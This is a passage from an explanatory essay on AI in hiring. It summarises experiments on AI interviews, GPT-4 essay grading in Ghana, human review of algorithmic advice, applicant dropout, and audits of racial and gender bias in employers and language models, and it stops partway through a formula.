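The AI didn't make hiring faster. Among people who applied remotely and started work, the median wait for an interview was 0.3 days with the AI and 0.5 days with a recruiter. But recruiters took a median of 6.7 days to make an offer after an AI interview, compared with 2.6 days after their own. The whole process took a median of 22 days with the AI and 19 without it, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance. A recruiter who has just spoken to an applicant can decide almost immediately, whereas the AI's interviews have to wait until somebody reviews them. Letting software make the decision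 as well would remove that wait, but this experiment automated only the interview.

### Checking skills before the shortlist

In the Philippines, the AI replaced a conversation applicants would have had anyway. An employer can also add an AI interview before recruiters choose a shortlist. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this at micro1, an online recruitment platform.

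Micro1's software makes a list of skills from the job description. In a conversation of 30 to 40 minutes, it asks an opening question about each skill and follows up on the answers. Applicants for technical jobs also do a short coding task. The recruiter receives a report that rates each skill as "Not Familiar", "Junior", "Mid-level" or "Senior" and gives an overall score out of 100.

The first experiment tested whether this report helps recruiters choose. It covered 1,108 people who had completed the AI interview for one of four software jobs. For a random half of them, recruiters saw the résumé and a score based on its keywords. For the other half, different recruiters also saw the AI's report. The recruiters shortlisted 140 people, and hiring managers who knew nothing about the experiment interviewed them. Of those shortlisted with the report, 46 percent passed the interview, compared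 with 29 percent of those shortlisted without it.

That is a difference of 17.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.5. A standard error measures how far chance typically moves an estimate, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate. The report's real benefit could therefore be from about 1 to 34 points.

In the second experiment, 34,493 people applied for one junior programming job. Aka and colleagues randomly assigned 8,957 of them to the usual résumé screening and invited the other 25,536 to an AI interview. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group. In the final interview, 19 from the AI group and 12 from the résumé group passed, a difference of 20 percentage points with a standard error of 11.8. If the AI interview made no difference, a gap this large would still occur by chance about 15 percent of the time. Adjusting for the finalists'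 characteristics gives larger and clearer differences in both experiments, but the second result still depends on a difference of seven people. Recruiters also had more people to choose from in the AI group, which in one simulation accounted for 4.5 of the 20 points by itself.

The report probably helped because résumé scores hardly distinguished the best applicants from one another. Finalists chosen without the report averaged 92 out of a possible 96.5. Recruiters who had the report chose the kind of applicants a keyword filter tends to reject. These applicants' résumé scores were about 5.5 points lower, but they were much more likely to rate at least "Mid-level" on every skill.

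The interviews also exposed false claims. In the second experiment, about 21 percent of applicants who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill in which the AI rated them "Not Familiar", and 7.5 percent had done so for all three required skills. An independent developer checked 60 transcripts and agreed with the AI 96 percent of the time about whether the applicant had shown any ability in a skill. Whenever they disagreed, the developer was stricter.

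An AI interview adds the most information when applicants have short careers. Aka and colleagues used micro1's past records to build models that predict who will pass the final interview. For junior jobs, a model with only the usual information ranked a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one 62 percent of the time, and adding the AI's ratings raised this to 79 percent. For other jobs, the figure rose from 78 to 86 percent, a smaller gain because a long career already provides a lot of information.

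These results show that hiring managers liked more of the finalists, which is weaker evidence than good performance on the job would be. A manager and an AI that ask about the same skills in the same sort of conversation may agree and still both misjudge whether someone is reliable. Two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1, and the company keeps its prompts and scoring method secret. The managers made their decisions without seeing the AI's report, though.

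### Why so many applicants drop out

Only 25 percent of the people micro1 invited completed the AI interview. Recruiters could still shortlist the rest, but in practice they ignored them.

Avery and colleagues measured how much of this loss comes from the interview itself. In 2024 they advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. One randomly chosen group only had to click a link to confirm their interest, and 85 percent did. Of those invited to a live online interview with a person, 68 percent took part. Of those invited to a one-way interview, 40 percent completed it, about 53 percent lower than the first group's rate.

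Clicking a link takes almost no effort, so any interview would cause some of that drop. The live interview is a fairer comparison, although only 94 people were invited to one. The drop was still 28 points larger for the one-way interview, even though applicants could record their answers whenever they liked.

Completion differed by only about 3 points between applicants told that software would score their answers and those told that people would, which could be chance. AI scoring was therefore not the main reason applicants dropped out. Asking for video instead of audio lowered completion by 6 points. Avery and colleagues also showed sample invitations to 606 people with suitable skills. Those who saw the one-way invitation thought the process was less fair and guessed that the employer had invited 35 percent of applicants, compared with 21 percent for a live interview. Their guess makes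 sense, because an employer that can interview everyone cheaply has less reason to invite only people with a good chance of being hired.

Losing applicants matters because strong ones left too. In the top tenth by résumé score, 92 percent clicked the link but only 44 percent completed the one-way interview. This drop of 47 percentage points was about the same as everyone else's. Aka and colleagues similarly found that education, experience, gender and résumé quality together explained less than 1 percent of the variation in who dropped out. After accounting for those characteristics, they found that applicants who seemed likely to pass the AI interview were no more likely to complete it.

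Women were 5 points less likely than men to complete the one-way interview, although equal shares of both had clicked the link. At micro1 the gap was between 1 and 2 points. Avery and colleagues found no similar pattern by race.

Applicants who drop out of an AI interview may want a new job less than those who complete it. Aka and colleagues checked the LinkedIn profiles of 3,641 applicants after five months. Of those who had completed the interview but failed it, 21 percent reported a new job, compared with 16 percent of those who had never completed it. If people had dropped out mainly because they had better offers, the dropouts should have reported more new jobs. The result fits with people who complete the interview searching harder, but they may also just be more likely to keep their profiles up to date.

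Even if the 5-point difference is real, it is too small to justify treating everyone who drops out as unmotivated. The billing clerk may badly want the job and still not have 40 quiet minutes between her shifts and her family. An employer that ignores everyone who doesn't complete the interview is using another screening rule, with many of the faults of the older ones.

The insurer can calculate what it loses under this rule. If 250 of its 1,000 applicants complete the interview, and completing it is unrelated to ability, the insurer chooses its 20 hires from 250 people instead of 1,000. Their average standard score falls from 2.42 to about 1.86. To make up for this, the interview has to raise the validity of the insurer's choices by about 30 percent, for example from 0.30 to 0.39. A good structured interview might do that, but none of these three experiments measured how well the interview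 predicts job performance. If only 25 of the 1,000 applicants could do the work, about six of them would complete the interview, too few to fill the 20 posts.

### Who pays for the interview

Aka and colleagues calculate that about 6,400 people spent 4,170 hours on AI interviews for the junior programming job. They estimate that recruiters' work fell from about 160 hours to 82, because a larger share of finalists passed and recruiters had to find fewer of them. At $55 an hour, the saving is about $4,300. For this estimate, they assumed a working routine rather than timing the recruiters.

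On these figures, applicants spent about 53 hours for every hour that a recruiter saved. If an hour of an applicant's time is worth more than about $1, applicants lost more than the employer saved on recruiters. Better matches between people and jobs could make up for this loss, but the experiment didn't follow the hires long enough to tell.

This burden arises mainly when an employer adds an interview for people who would otherwise only have sent a résumé. In the Philippines, applicants faced an interview either way. Employers could reduce it by interviewing fewer people, but they would then have to choose them by résumé and would miss some of the applicants the interview is good at finding. A ten-minute interview for everyone might be a better compromise, though none of these studies tested one on its own.

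### Can software score the answers better?

Recruiters judged the applicants interviewed by the AI in the Philippines and by micro1's AI, although micro1's gave them ratings. Avery and colleagues compared human and software judgments directly. The platform's software and four experienced evaluators from a recruitment firm scored the same 1,019 one-way interviews. About a year later, the researchers checked the applicants' LinkedIn profiles to see how their careers had gone.

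Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role. For the evaluators' scores, the difference was 3.9 points. When the researchers considered both scores together, the AI score still predicted a difference of 6.8 points, while the evaluators' scores predicted less than 1 point. Among applicants who had been unemployed, the AI score also predicted who found work, but the evaluators' scores hardly did.

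The interviews also contained information that a résumé score missed. In an analysis that included all three scores, the AI's interview score and a commercial résumé score both predicted new jobs, with differences of 6.4 and 5.1 points respectively.

All of these predictions were weak, however. The AI score alone explained about 2 percent of the variation in who got a new job, a correlation of 0.14, compared with about 0.08 for the evaluators. The statistical evidence that the AI predicted this better than the evaluators is only suggestive. Getting a new job is also a loose measure of quality, because it counts a good programmer who stayed put as a failure and doesn't measure how well anyone performed.

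Although the software learned from experts' ratings, it may have done better than experienced evaluators because it was more consistent. For the same reason, a formula can beat the recruiter whose decisions it copies.

The evaluators apparently made up their minds early. Their score for an applicant's first answer correlated above 0.80 with their score for each later answer, compared with around 0.5 for the AI. Some of that correlation may exist because applicants who answer one question well also tend to answer the next one well. But adding the evaluators' scores for the later questions barely improved predictions, whereas adding the AI's scores did improve them.

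Their scores also changed with the time of day. Each evaluator scored about 250 interviews in random order, so applicants should have been equally good at any hour. But scores were lowest in the late morning and rose towards the evening, and they predicted new jobs less well as the day went on. An employer could fix part of this without AI by having a different person score each question, so that an applicant's good first answer can't affect the marks for later ones.

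The AI and the human evaluators also produced very different shortlists. Of the applicants who completed the interviews, 59 percent were men and 32 percent came from racial minorities underrepresented in technology, mostly Black and Hispanic applicants. Among the evaluators' top tenth, 63 percent were men and 30 percent came from these minorities. In the AI's top tenth, both figures were 42 percent. The AI's scores predicted careers about equally well for men and women and for different racial groups, so there is no sign that its shortlist differed because it judged some groups less accurately. An employer that uses both the one-way format and the AI scoring would therefore lose some women at the recording stage, then rank the remaining women higher than its recruiters would have.

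### What choosing an interviewer reveals

In the Philippines, 78 percent of the applicants who could choose their interviewer picked the AI, likely in part because it was available at any hour. Those who picked it had slightly lower test scores, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in English and 47.5 out of 100 in reasoning, compared with 3.37 and 49.8 for those who picked a person.

Applicants have some idea of their own strengths, so it makes sense for them to choose the interviewer they expect to do better with. An employer can learn from that choice. Suppose half of the insurer's applicants are strong and half are weak, and that 70 percent of the strong and 86 percent of the weak choose the AI. Of every 100 applicants, 78 choose the AI, and 35 of those (45 percent) are strong. The other 22 choose a person, and 15 of those (68 percent) are strong. If two applicants then do equally well in their interviews,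 the one who chose a person is more likely to be strong.

Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi that uses data from the same experiment to work out who gains when applicants choose their interviewer. If the employer ignores the choice, applicants benefit because they can pick the interviewer who makes them look better, and the employer hires more weak applicants as well as more strong ones. If the employer uses the choice to judge applicants without their knowing, it hires more accurately, and strong applicants gain at the expense of weak ones. If everyone knows that the choice counts, weak applicants have a reason to ask for a person so that they are harder to tell apart from strong ones. The model predicts that they still do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

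The real differences in test scores were small, so the choice reveals much less about any one applicant than the invented percentages suggest. The clerk might choose the AI only because she works days at the hospital and can't talk to a recruiter until ten at night. To avoid marking her down for that, the insurer could hide her choice from the person who decides, though according to the model this would make its decisions somewhat less accurate. PSG did something similar with its remote applicants. Recruiters could see that an AI had held an interview, but not whether the applicant had asked for it.

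## Is a machine deciding alone better than a machine advising a person?

In most experiments so far, people still decided whom to hire or shortlist. To test full automation, an employer has to let software alone decide some applications and people decide others. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) did this with a non-profit in Ghana, and added a third group in which software advised a person.

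### Choosing teachers in Ghana

The organisation places recent graduates in disadvantaged rural schools for two years. Applicants answer six essay questions, such as what an excellent education is or what challenge they have overcome. Evaluators grade each answer from 1 to 5 using detailed criteria, and the organisation invites anyone who scores at least 18 in total to a day of in-person assessment. Applicants spend that day solving a problem, working in a group, teaching a mock lesson and having an interview. Those who average at least 50 out of 100 get an offer.

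The researchers had GPT-4, a large language model, grade the essays using a slightly expanded version of the same criteria, without training it on past applicants. They randomly assigned 697 applications to three groups. In the first, evaluators graded without GPT-4. In the second, evaluators entered a grade, saw GPT-4's grade and then entered a final one. In the third, only GPT-4's grades counted, without human review. Different people assessed the applicants in person, without knowing which group each applicant came from.

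| Share of all applicants in the group | Evaluators alone | Evaluators with GPT-4's advice | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 59% | 66% | 93% |
| Attended the assessment | 28% | 33% | 48% |
| Received an offer | 21% | 25% | 39% |
| Accepted it | 15% | 16% | 26% |

Awuah and colleagues define hiring success as an applicant receiving and accepting an offer. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they found that fully automating the essay stage with GPT-4 raised the success rate by about 11 percentage points, or 73 percent, compared with evaluators alone. Giving evaluators GPT-4's advice raised it by only 2 points, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two uses of GPT-4 is unlikely to be chance.

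The advice changed little because evaluators mostly kept their own grades. When their first grade differed from GPT-4's, their final grade still differed 81 percent of the time. GPT-4 usually gave the higher grade, but evaluators changed theirs in only 23 percent of those cases, compared with 62 percent when GPT-4's grade was lower. Grading also took 13 to 17 percent longer with the advice, so the organisation used more staff time without clearly getting more teachers.

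Suspicion of AI-written essays seems to explain some of the overrides. A detection program classified about 45 percent of the answers as AI-written. The grading criteria didn't cover AI use, but evaluators became stricter about such answers as they read more of them, and they overrode GPT-4 more often on them. When GPT-4 only advised, about 16 percent of applicants with entirely AI-written applications got an offer, compared with 29 percent of the others. When GPT-4 decided alone and nearly everyone got an invitation, about 43 percent of them got an offer, compared with 37 percent of the others. Applicants who had used AI therefore did at least as well in person, and the organisation probably missed some good teachers because of the evaluators' suspicion.

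### How much of the gain came from inviting more people?

GPT-4 invited 93 percent of its group. The organisation could have invited about as many without AI by lowering the pass mark. When evaluators graded alone, 35 percent of the applicants they invited received an offer. If the applicants they rejected would have done equally well, inviting 93 percent would have raised the share of all applicants with an offer from 21 to 32 percent. GPT-4 raised that share by 18 percentage points, and on this assumption more than 11 of those points came from inviting more people.

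This suited an organisation that leaves posts empty when it can't find enough good candidates, but it would not suit the insurer, which has 20 posts to fill and doesn't need 930 interviews. Awuah and colleagues say the results might differ where interviews cost more.

The researchers compared the 50 applicants with the highest grades in each group, plus any ties, to separate better grading from more generous grading. About 32 percent of these applicants got an offer when evaluators graded alone, 40 percent when evaluators had GPT-4's advice, and 49 percent when GPT-4 decided alone. The 17-point difference between GPT-4 alone and evaluators alone is unlikely to be chance, but the 9-point difference between GPT-4 alone and GPT-4 as an adviser could be. The comparison also slightly favors advice, because that group's top 50 came from 328 applicants, while GPT-4's came from only 175.

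There is fairly good evidence that GPT-4 graded these essays better than the evaluators did. It was also more consistent, agreeing with itself almost 80 percent of the time, while two evaluators who graded the same answer agreed only 44 percent of the time. The evidence that it should decide alone rather than advise is much weaker when both methods invite the same number of people.

The experiment also stopped at the job offer, so nobody knows which group taught better. It used a March 2023 version of GPT-4, which is several generations old. A current model would probably grade at least as well, but evaluators might still ignore its grades.

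### Ignoring the advice or copying it

The Ghanaian result fits a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. This is a demanding comparison, since a recruiter with AI may beat a recruiter without it and still do worse than the AI alone, but it is the right one for an employer that could let the software decide.

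A person advised by a program can go wrong by rejecting good advice or by accepting bad advice without checking it. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) set out to study the second mistake, starting from the fact that checking takes effort. Suppose a recruiter finds it worthwhile to check an application only if the program has more than a 20 percent chance of being wrong. She then checks everything if the program is right 75 percent of the time, but nothing if it is right 85 percent of the time. If checking always reveals the right answer, she makes no mistakes with the worse program and 15 in every 100 with the better one.

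To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge 44 applications for a software engineering job. The recruiters had to pick out applicants with enough mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so every decision had a right answer. Most recruiters got recommendations from a program and read in the instructions how accurate it was. They also had practice rounds in which they learned whether each decision was correct.

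| Accuracy of the program alone | Accuracy of recruiters who had it |
|---|---|
| No program | 72% |
| About 75% | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% |

Recruiters paid less attention when they had reason to trust the program. They spent about 30 seconds on each application with the 75 percent program and 19 seconds with the 85 percent one. But the evidence that the worse program led to better decisions is weak. The one-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the difference on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence was only borderline statistically significant.

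The bigger loss in this experiment came from rejecting good advice. The 85 percent program was wrong in 15 of every 100 cases, but the recruiters who had it were wrong in about 26, so they must have rejected correct advice in at least 10 or 11 of every 100 cases. They would have done better by copying every recommendation. Recruiters working without a program were right only 72 percent of the time, so checking does not always reveal the truth, although the theory assumes it does.

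People copy advice more readily when they see nothing that contradicts it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 Americans to choose three of five applicants to interview. The participants were recruited online, and most had little or no hiring experience. They had four minutes to read the résumés. Two white applicants and two Black, Asian or Hispanic applicants were about equally qualified, and the fifth applicant was clearly unsuitable. Participants chose white and non-white applicants about equally often when they saw no recommendations or balanced ones.

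When simulated AI recommendations favoured only white applicants for well-paid jobs, participants chose a white majority 90 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when the recommendations favoured only the other applicants. When the bias was milder and modelled on that of real language models, participants' choices closely matched the recommendations. The recommendations swayed even some participants who considered them poor. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand seemed to shift choices by about 13 percentage points in some comparisons, but none of these was statistically significant on its own.

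These participants may not have been careless. The four suitable applicants were equally good, so following the advice did not lead to a worse choice, and any single recommendation looked reasonable. The bias was visible only across many recommendations, so even a conscientious reviewer who sees one application at a time can hardly notice it.

Professionals don't seem to be much better at noticing biased advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with either fair or biased recommendations. They followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, so they weren't approving everything, but they were as likely to follow biased advice as fair advice. EU Policy Lab (2025), which reported the results for the European Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

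Experts may also barely react to a score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random. The models put more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but a higher score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. This protected applicants from the random choice of model. It also suggests that the officers made little use of any information in the scores, although the experiment can't show whether they would have decided worse without them.

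### When a reviewer helps

Whether review improves decisions depends on which ones the reviewer changes. Suppose the insurer's software makes 100 decisions about whom to interview and gets 80 right. An override of a wrong decision adds one correct decision, and an override of a right one removes one:

correct decisions after review = correct decisions before + good overrides − bad overrides

Suppose the software gets 80 of 100 decisions right. If the reviewer overrides 20 decisions at random, she will fix about 4 mistakes and reverse about 16 correct decisions, leaving about 68 correct. She has to be right in more than half of her overrides to improve on the software, and in somewhat more than that to justify her wages.

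Now suppose she is quite good at this, catching 60 percent of the software's mistakes and overturning only 10 percent of its correct decisions.

| Software's correct decisions | Good overrides | Bad overrides | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12 | 8 | 84 |
| 90 | 6 | 9 | 87 |
| 95 | 3 | 9.5 | 88.5 |

The same reviewer improves the weakest program's decisions but makes those of the two better programs worse, although she works equally hard each time. With a better program, she has fewer mistakes to catch and more chances to overturn a correct decision. Her reviews stop helping once the program is right about 86 percent of the time. A review process that used to help may therefore no longer help after an employer upgrades its software.

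A reviewer can improve on the system's decisions if she overrides it mainly when she has relevant information the system lacks. Lee and colleagues describe a study of a child-welfare hotline where this seems to have happened. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score on their screen was a wrong estimate of the risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had other information about the family, so they could tell that something was wrong.

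The Ghanaian evaluators had no extra information, because they read the same essays as GPT-4 and graded them by nearly the same criteria. The managers who overrode the three-colour job test had met the applicants, but those who overrode it most often still made worse hires. Extra information is not enough if the reviewer also acts on impressions that don't predict job performance.

People also tend to count the same information twice. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports a study of radiologists who gave too little weight to an AI's prediction and didn't allow for how often they and the AI were looking at the same evidence. A recruiter might do this with the billing clerk, first marking her down for having no insurance experience and then treating the software's low score as a second reason to reject her, when the missing experience is the only reason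 the score is low. A reviewer who had worked in hospital billing could add new information, because she would know how much of that work involves checking claims.

An MIT Sloan article on the 106 experiments says that combining people and AI is most promising for tasks that people do better than AI alone. Fewer stages of hiring may fit that description as the software improves. But a person can still learn things that are not in an applicant's file, for example by calling a former supervisor.

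### Dividing the decisions

Employers can have people review some of the software's decisions rather than all or none. One option is to let software advance applicants automatically and have people review only the rejections, which is roughly what the company in Cowgill's résumé experiment did. At the job site Jobindex, according to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters assess the software's recommendations and add candidates from their own searches.

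If a person reviews only the applicants the software rejects, an override can only add someone to the interview list, so a mistaken override adds one unnecessary interview. How much work this saves depends on how many applicants the software rejects. In Ghana, GPT-4 rejected 13 of the 175 applicants, and a person could have reread those in an afternoon. At the insurer, software that picks 50 people for interviews leaves 950 rejections to review, which is almost as much work as reviewing all 1,000 applicants.

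The reviewer would also be looking for a few good applicants among many weak ones. Suppose 30 of the 950 rejected applicants deserved an interview. The reviewer from the example, who catches 60 percent of mistakes and overturns 10 percent of correct decisions, would reinstate 18 of them, along with 92 people the software had correctly rejected. The insurer would then hold 160 interviews instead of 50.

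An employer could instead review only the most suspicious rejections. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested a method that ranks decisions by how strongly bias seems to have affected them. Reviewing the top 5 percent uncovered 55 percent of the applicants whom bias had harmed, compared with 6 percent for a random check of the same size. But the method is designed to detect bias, so it might miss someone whom the software rejected for using the wrong words.

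Another benefit of reviewing rejections is that applicants like it. Zhao and Wei describe two 2026 studies in which applicants thought better of an organisation when a manager reviewed the AI's rejection. The studies didn't establish that the reviewed decisions were more accurate.

A second option is for software to decide the clear cases and pass the borderline ones to a person. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) measured how many cases would go to a person, using 216 invented interview answers. One version of the software decided 200 of them and disagreed with the reference judgments on 9. A more cautious version decided 154, leaving 46 more for a person, and disagreed on 3.

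Another check sent an answer to a human reviewer unless the software reached the same decision on three wordings of it. This added 11 answers for review, and the software's decision had matched the reference judgment on 10 of them. The reference judgments came partly from AI and not from hiring results, so the experiment shows how much review work such checks add but can't show how many good hires they save.

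People may also struggle to judge borderline cases. In *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions* (Abril, Rangel and Zanoni, 2025), 277 recruiters in Ecuador chose between pairs of applicants with roughly equal qualifications. Their choices most closely resembled a mixture of about 89 percent random selection and 11 percent selection by AI. The recruiters had little basis for choosing, but applicants near a cut-off are often just as evenly matched, so paying a recruiter to reread their files may do no better than choosing at random. Zhao and Wei suggest that a system could instead request missing information when a case is uncertain. The insurer could give its borderline applicants a short test or a phone call, which would give the reviewer new information.

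Even then, this design misses mistakes when the wrong score is far from borderline. A keyword filter gives the billing clerk the lowest possible score, so nobody would review her application.

The third option is to have a person and the software score each applicant separately and then average the scores. The person can't copy a score she hasn't seen, and she can't veto the software either. If both scores are on the same scale with the same spread, the result is

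validity of the average = (validity of the person + validity of the software) ÷ √(2 × (1 + r))

where r is the correlation between the two scores. Take the figures from the research on formulas and experts, 0.28 for the person and 0.44 for the software. If r is 0.1, the average has a validity of 0.49, better than either alone. If r is 0.5, it drops to 0.42, and the insurer would do better to use the software by itself. The break-even is an r of about 0.34. The less the two scores overlap, the more the person contributes, so she should judge something the software can't, such as a conversation or a work sample.

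On the earlier assumptions and with an r of 0.1, averaging would be worth about $22,000 a year to the insurer. Having recruiters score all 1,000 applicants would cost about $25,000 more than using software alone, but the insurer would pay that once and keep the better hires for several years.

Weighting the person's and the software's scores equally can also give the person too much influence. In the experiment with one-way interviews, experienced evaluators' scores added almost nothing to the software's prediction of who would get a new job, so averaging the two would probably have predicted worse than the software alone.

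*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* proves that any fixed rule for combining a person's and a machine's probabilities into a yes-or-no decision will in some situations be less accurate than the weaker of the two, unless it almost always follows the same one. This holds even when both are calibrated, meaning that events they rate at 70 percent happen 70 percent of the time. To check its own rule, the insurer would have to record both scores before anyone combines them, and compare each with how the people it hires turn out.

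## Does automation remove human bias?

Supporters who say that software removes bias from hiring may mean any of three things: that identical applications get identical results, that an applicant's race or sex makes no difference, or that different groups end up with similar selection rates. A system can meet one of these standards and fail the others. Here are four methods the insurer could use:

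| Method | Identical applications get identical results | Race and sex make no difference | Groups have similar selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that takes five points off every woman's score | Yes | No | No |
| A lottery | No | Yes | Yes, on average |
| A rule that rejects anyone with a six-month gap in employment | Yes | Yes | No, if more women than men have gaps |
| Software that ranks men and women separately and takes the top 5 percent of each | Yes | No | Yes |

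The five-point penalty for women is consistent because two women with the same application get the same score. The gap rule ignores an applicant's sex, but it will reject more women than men if more women have taken time off to look after relatives. Ranking men and women separately makes their selection rates equal, but it requires the software to take sex into account.

### The four-fifths rule

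Adverse impact means that one group's selection rate is much lower than the rate for the most selected group. As a rule of thumb, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 1978 guidelines generally treat a rate below four-fifths, or 80 percent, of the highest rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the insurer interviews 50 percent of men and 38 percent of women, the women's rate is 76 percent of the men's (38 ÷ 50), which is below the threshold.

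The ratio is not very informative when an employer hires few people. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply and the insurer draws its 20 hires by lottery. It passes with 11 of one sex and 9 of the other (a ratio of 0.82) but fails with 12 and 8 (0.67), so a fair lottery would fail about half the time.

An employer can also discriminate and still pass, as the best evidence on American employers shows.

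### How biased is hiring already?

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, and sent four pairs of applications to each job. In each pair, one application had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name.

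Employers contacted 24 percent of the applicants within 30 days. The rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for applicants with Black names, a gap equal to 9 percent of the Black contact rate. The two rates were roughly 23 and 25 percent, a ratio of about 0.92. These companies treated people differently because of their names, but as a group they would easily pass the four-fifths rule.

Companies varied widely around the average. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Software with a two-point racial gap would therefore narrow the gap at the worst companies and widen it at companies that had hardly any.

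These figures describe whole companies and not just their recruiters, because all the applications went through company websites that may have used screening software. But the gaps varied little between the outside firms that ran the websites, so Kline and colleagues think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain why some companies discriminated more than others.

### Why deleting names isn't enough

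If employers respond to names, one remedy is to remove them. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested how much a résumé still reveals without a name. They wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each. The qualifications stayed the same, but the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies varied to suggest a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman.

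The 18 language models the researchers tested could identify applicants' ethnicity and sex from résumés almost perfectly. The languages an applicant listed were enough to identify ethnicity. When the researchers removed them, one model's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is perfect. No single detail revealed sex as clearly. With only languages, the same model scored 0.47, roughly the same as guessing, but activities raised this to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98. Human volunteers who read the résumés identified sex and ethnicity about as well as the models did.

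The models also generally chose résumés that suggested a Chinese or Caucasian man most often, and those that suggested a Malay or Indian woman least often. When a model compared each version with a plain résumé without these details, the best-treated group's résumés won about 6 or 7 percentage points more often than the worst-treated group's.

The researchers deliberately used stereotypes, such as building computers for men and baking for women, so real résumés would usually give weaker clues. Some of the details may also be relevant to a job, as a robotics club might be for an engineer. But in a separate test of four models, the résumés differed only in the language listed, which no job required, and the version listing Chinese still won most often.

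An employer could also delete hobbies, but it can't delete everything related to race or sex without losing information it needs. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that language models responded to membership of a college's alumni network and favoured people linked to historically Black colleges. Deleting names also doesn't change the result of a rule such as the six-month gap, because the rule doesn't use names.

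### A test that didn't reduce minority hiring

Employers can try to reduce bias by removing information about applicants or by adding better information, such as test scores. Many people expected testing to hurt minority applicants, because they score lower on average on many standardised tests. The National Academies committee that reviewed Hunter's estimate of the gains from ability testing recommended adjusting the scores by race, although it had concluded that the test was not racially biased.

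In *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, Autor and Scarborough (2008) checked whether hiring tests have this effect by studying an American retail chain whose 1,363 stores introduced a test at different times between June 1999 and June 2000. Until then, managers had read a paper form and interviewed applicants. Afterwards, applicants also answered 100 personality questions on a computer, and managers saw a green, yellow or red rating before deciding whom to hire.

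A working-paper version, *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2004), reports that Black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations below white applicants on average, and Hispanic applicants 0.12 below. But in every estimate, the test changed the minority share of new hires by less than half a percentage point. Workers hired using the test stayed 10 to 12 percent longer. The gain was about 23 days for both white and Black workers and about 13 days for Hispanic workers, though the difference between Hispanic workers and the other groups could be due to chance.

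The economists explain this with a model of what a manager expects from an applicant:

expected performance = a × average for the applicant's group + b × interview impression + c × test score

The weights a, b and c add up to 1, and more precise information gets more weight. Without a test, c is 0. The economists' estimates of how precise each source was imply that a sensible manager would then put about 61 percent of the weight on the group average and 39 percent on the interview. With the test, the weights would be roughly 49 percent on the group average, 31 percent on the interview and 20 percent on the test, so the manager would rely less on the applicant's group and more on what the applicant has done.

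Minority applicants scored lower on average, but this didn't reduce their hiring because managers had already allowed for what the scores implied about the group. Before the test, Black workers at the chain left sooner than white workers on average, and managers' expectations apparently reflected this. The test therefore mainly helped managers choose better within each group.

The result would have been different if the test and the interviews had disagreed about how the groups compared. An accurate test would have lowered minority hiring if managers had been too generous to minority applicants, and raised it if managers had been prejudiced against them. Autor and Scarborough simulated six combinations of biased and unbiased tests and interviews, and only the one where both were unbiased fitted the data well.

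"Unbiased" here means only that managers' expectations were right on average for each group. A manager who marks down a Black applicant because Black workers at the chain tend to leave sooner is unbiased in this sense, but still treats the applicant differently because of race. The chain hadn't kept the old paper applications, so the economists had to assume that the mix of people applying to each store stayed the same. Managers also still made every decision. The study shows that a test can improve hiring without reducing the share of minority workers, but this depends on how biased the earlier method was.

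### What language models do with a name

A model can copy the prejudices in past hiring. The best-known example is a model for assessing résumés that Amazon began developing in 2014 and later abandoned, as Reuters reported in 2018. It had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men, and it marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon changed the model to ignore such words but couldn't be sure that it wouldn't use other details to tell men and women apart.

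A large language model may instead pick up prejudices from the text it learned from, though its developers then train it further to behave in certain ways. Researchers audit these models much as Kline and colleagues tested employers. They change the name on an application and see whether the answer changes. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real job advertisements and asked whether to call the applicant, yes or no. Only pairs with different answers affect the result:

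gap = (pairs where only the white name got a yes − pairs where only the Black name did) ÷ all pairs

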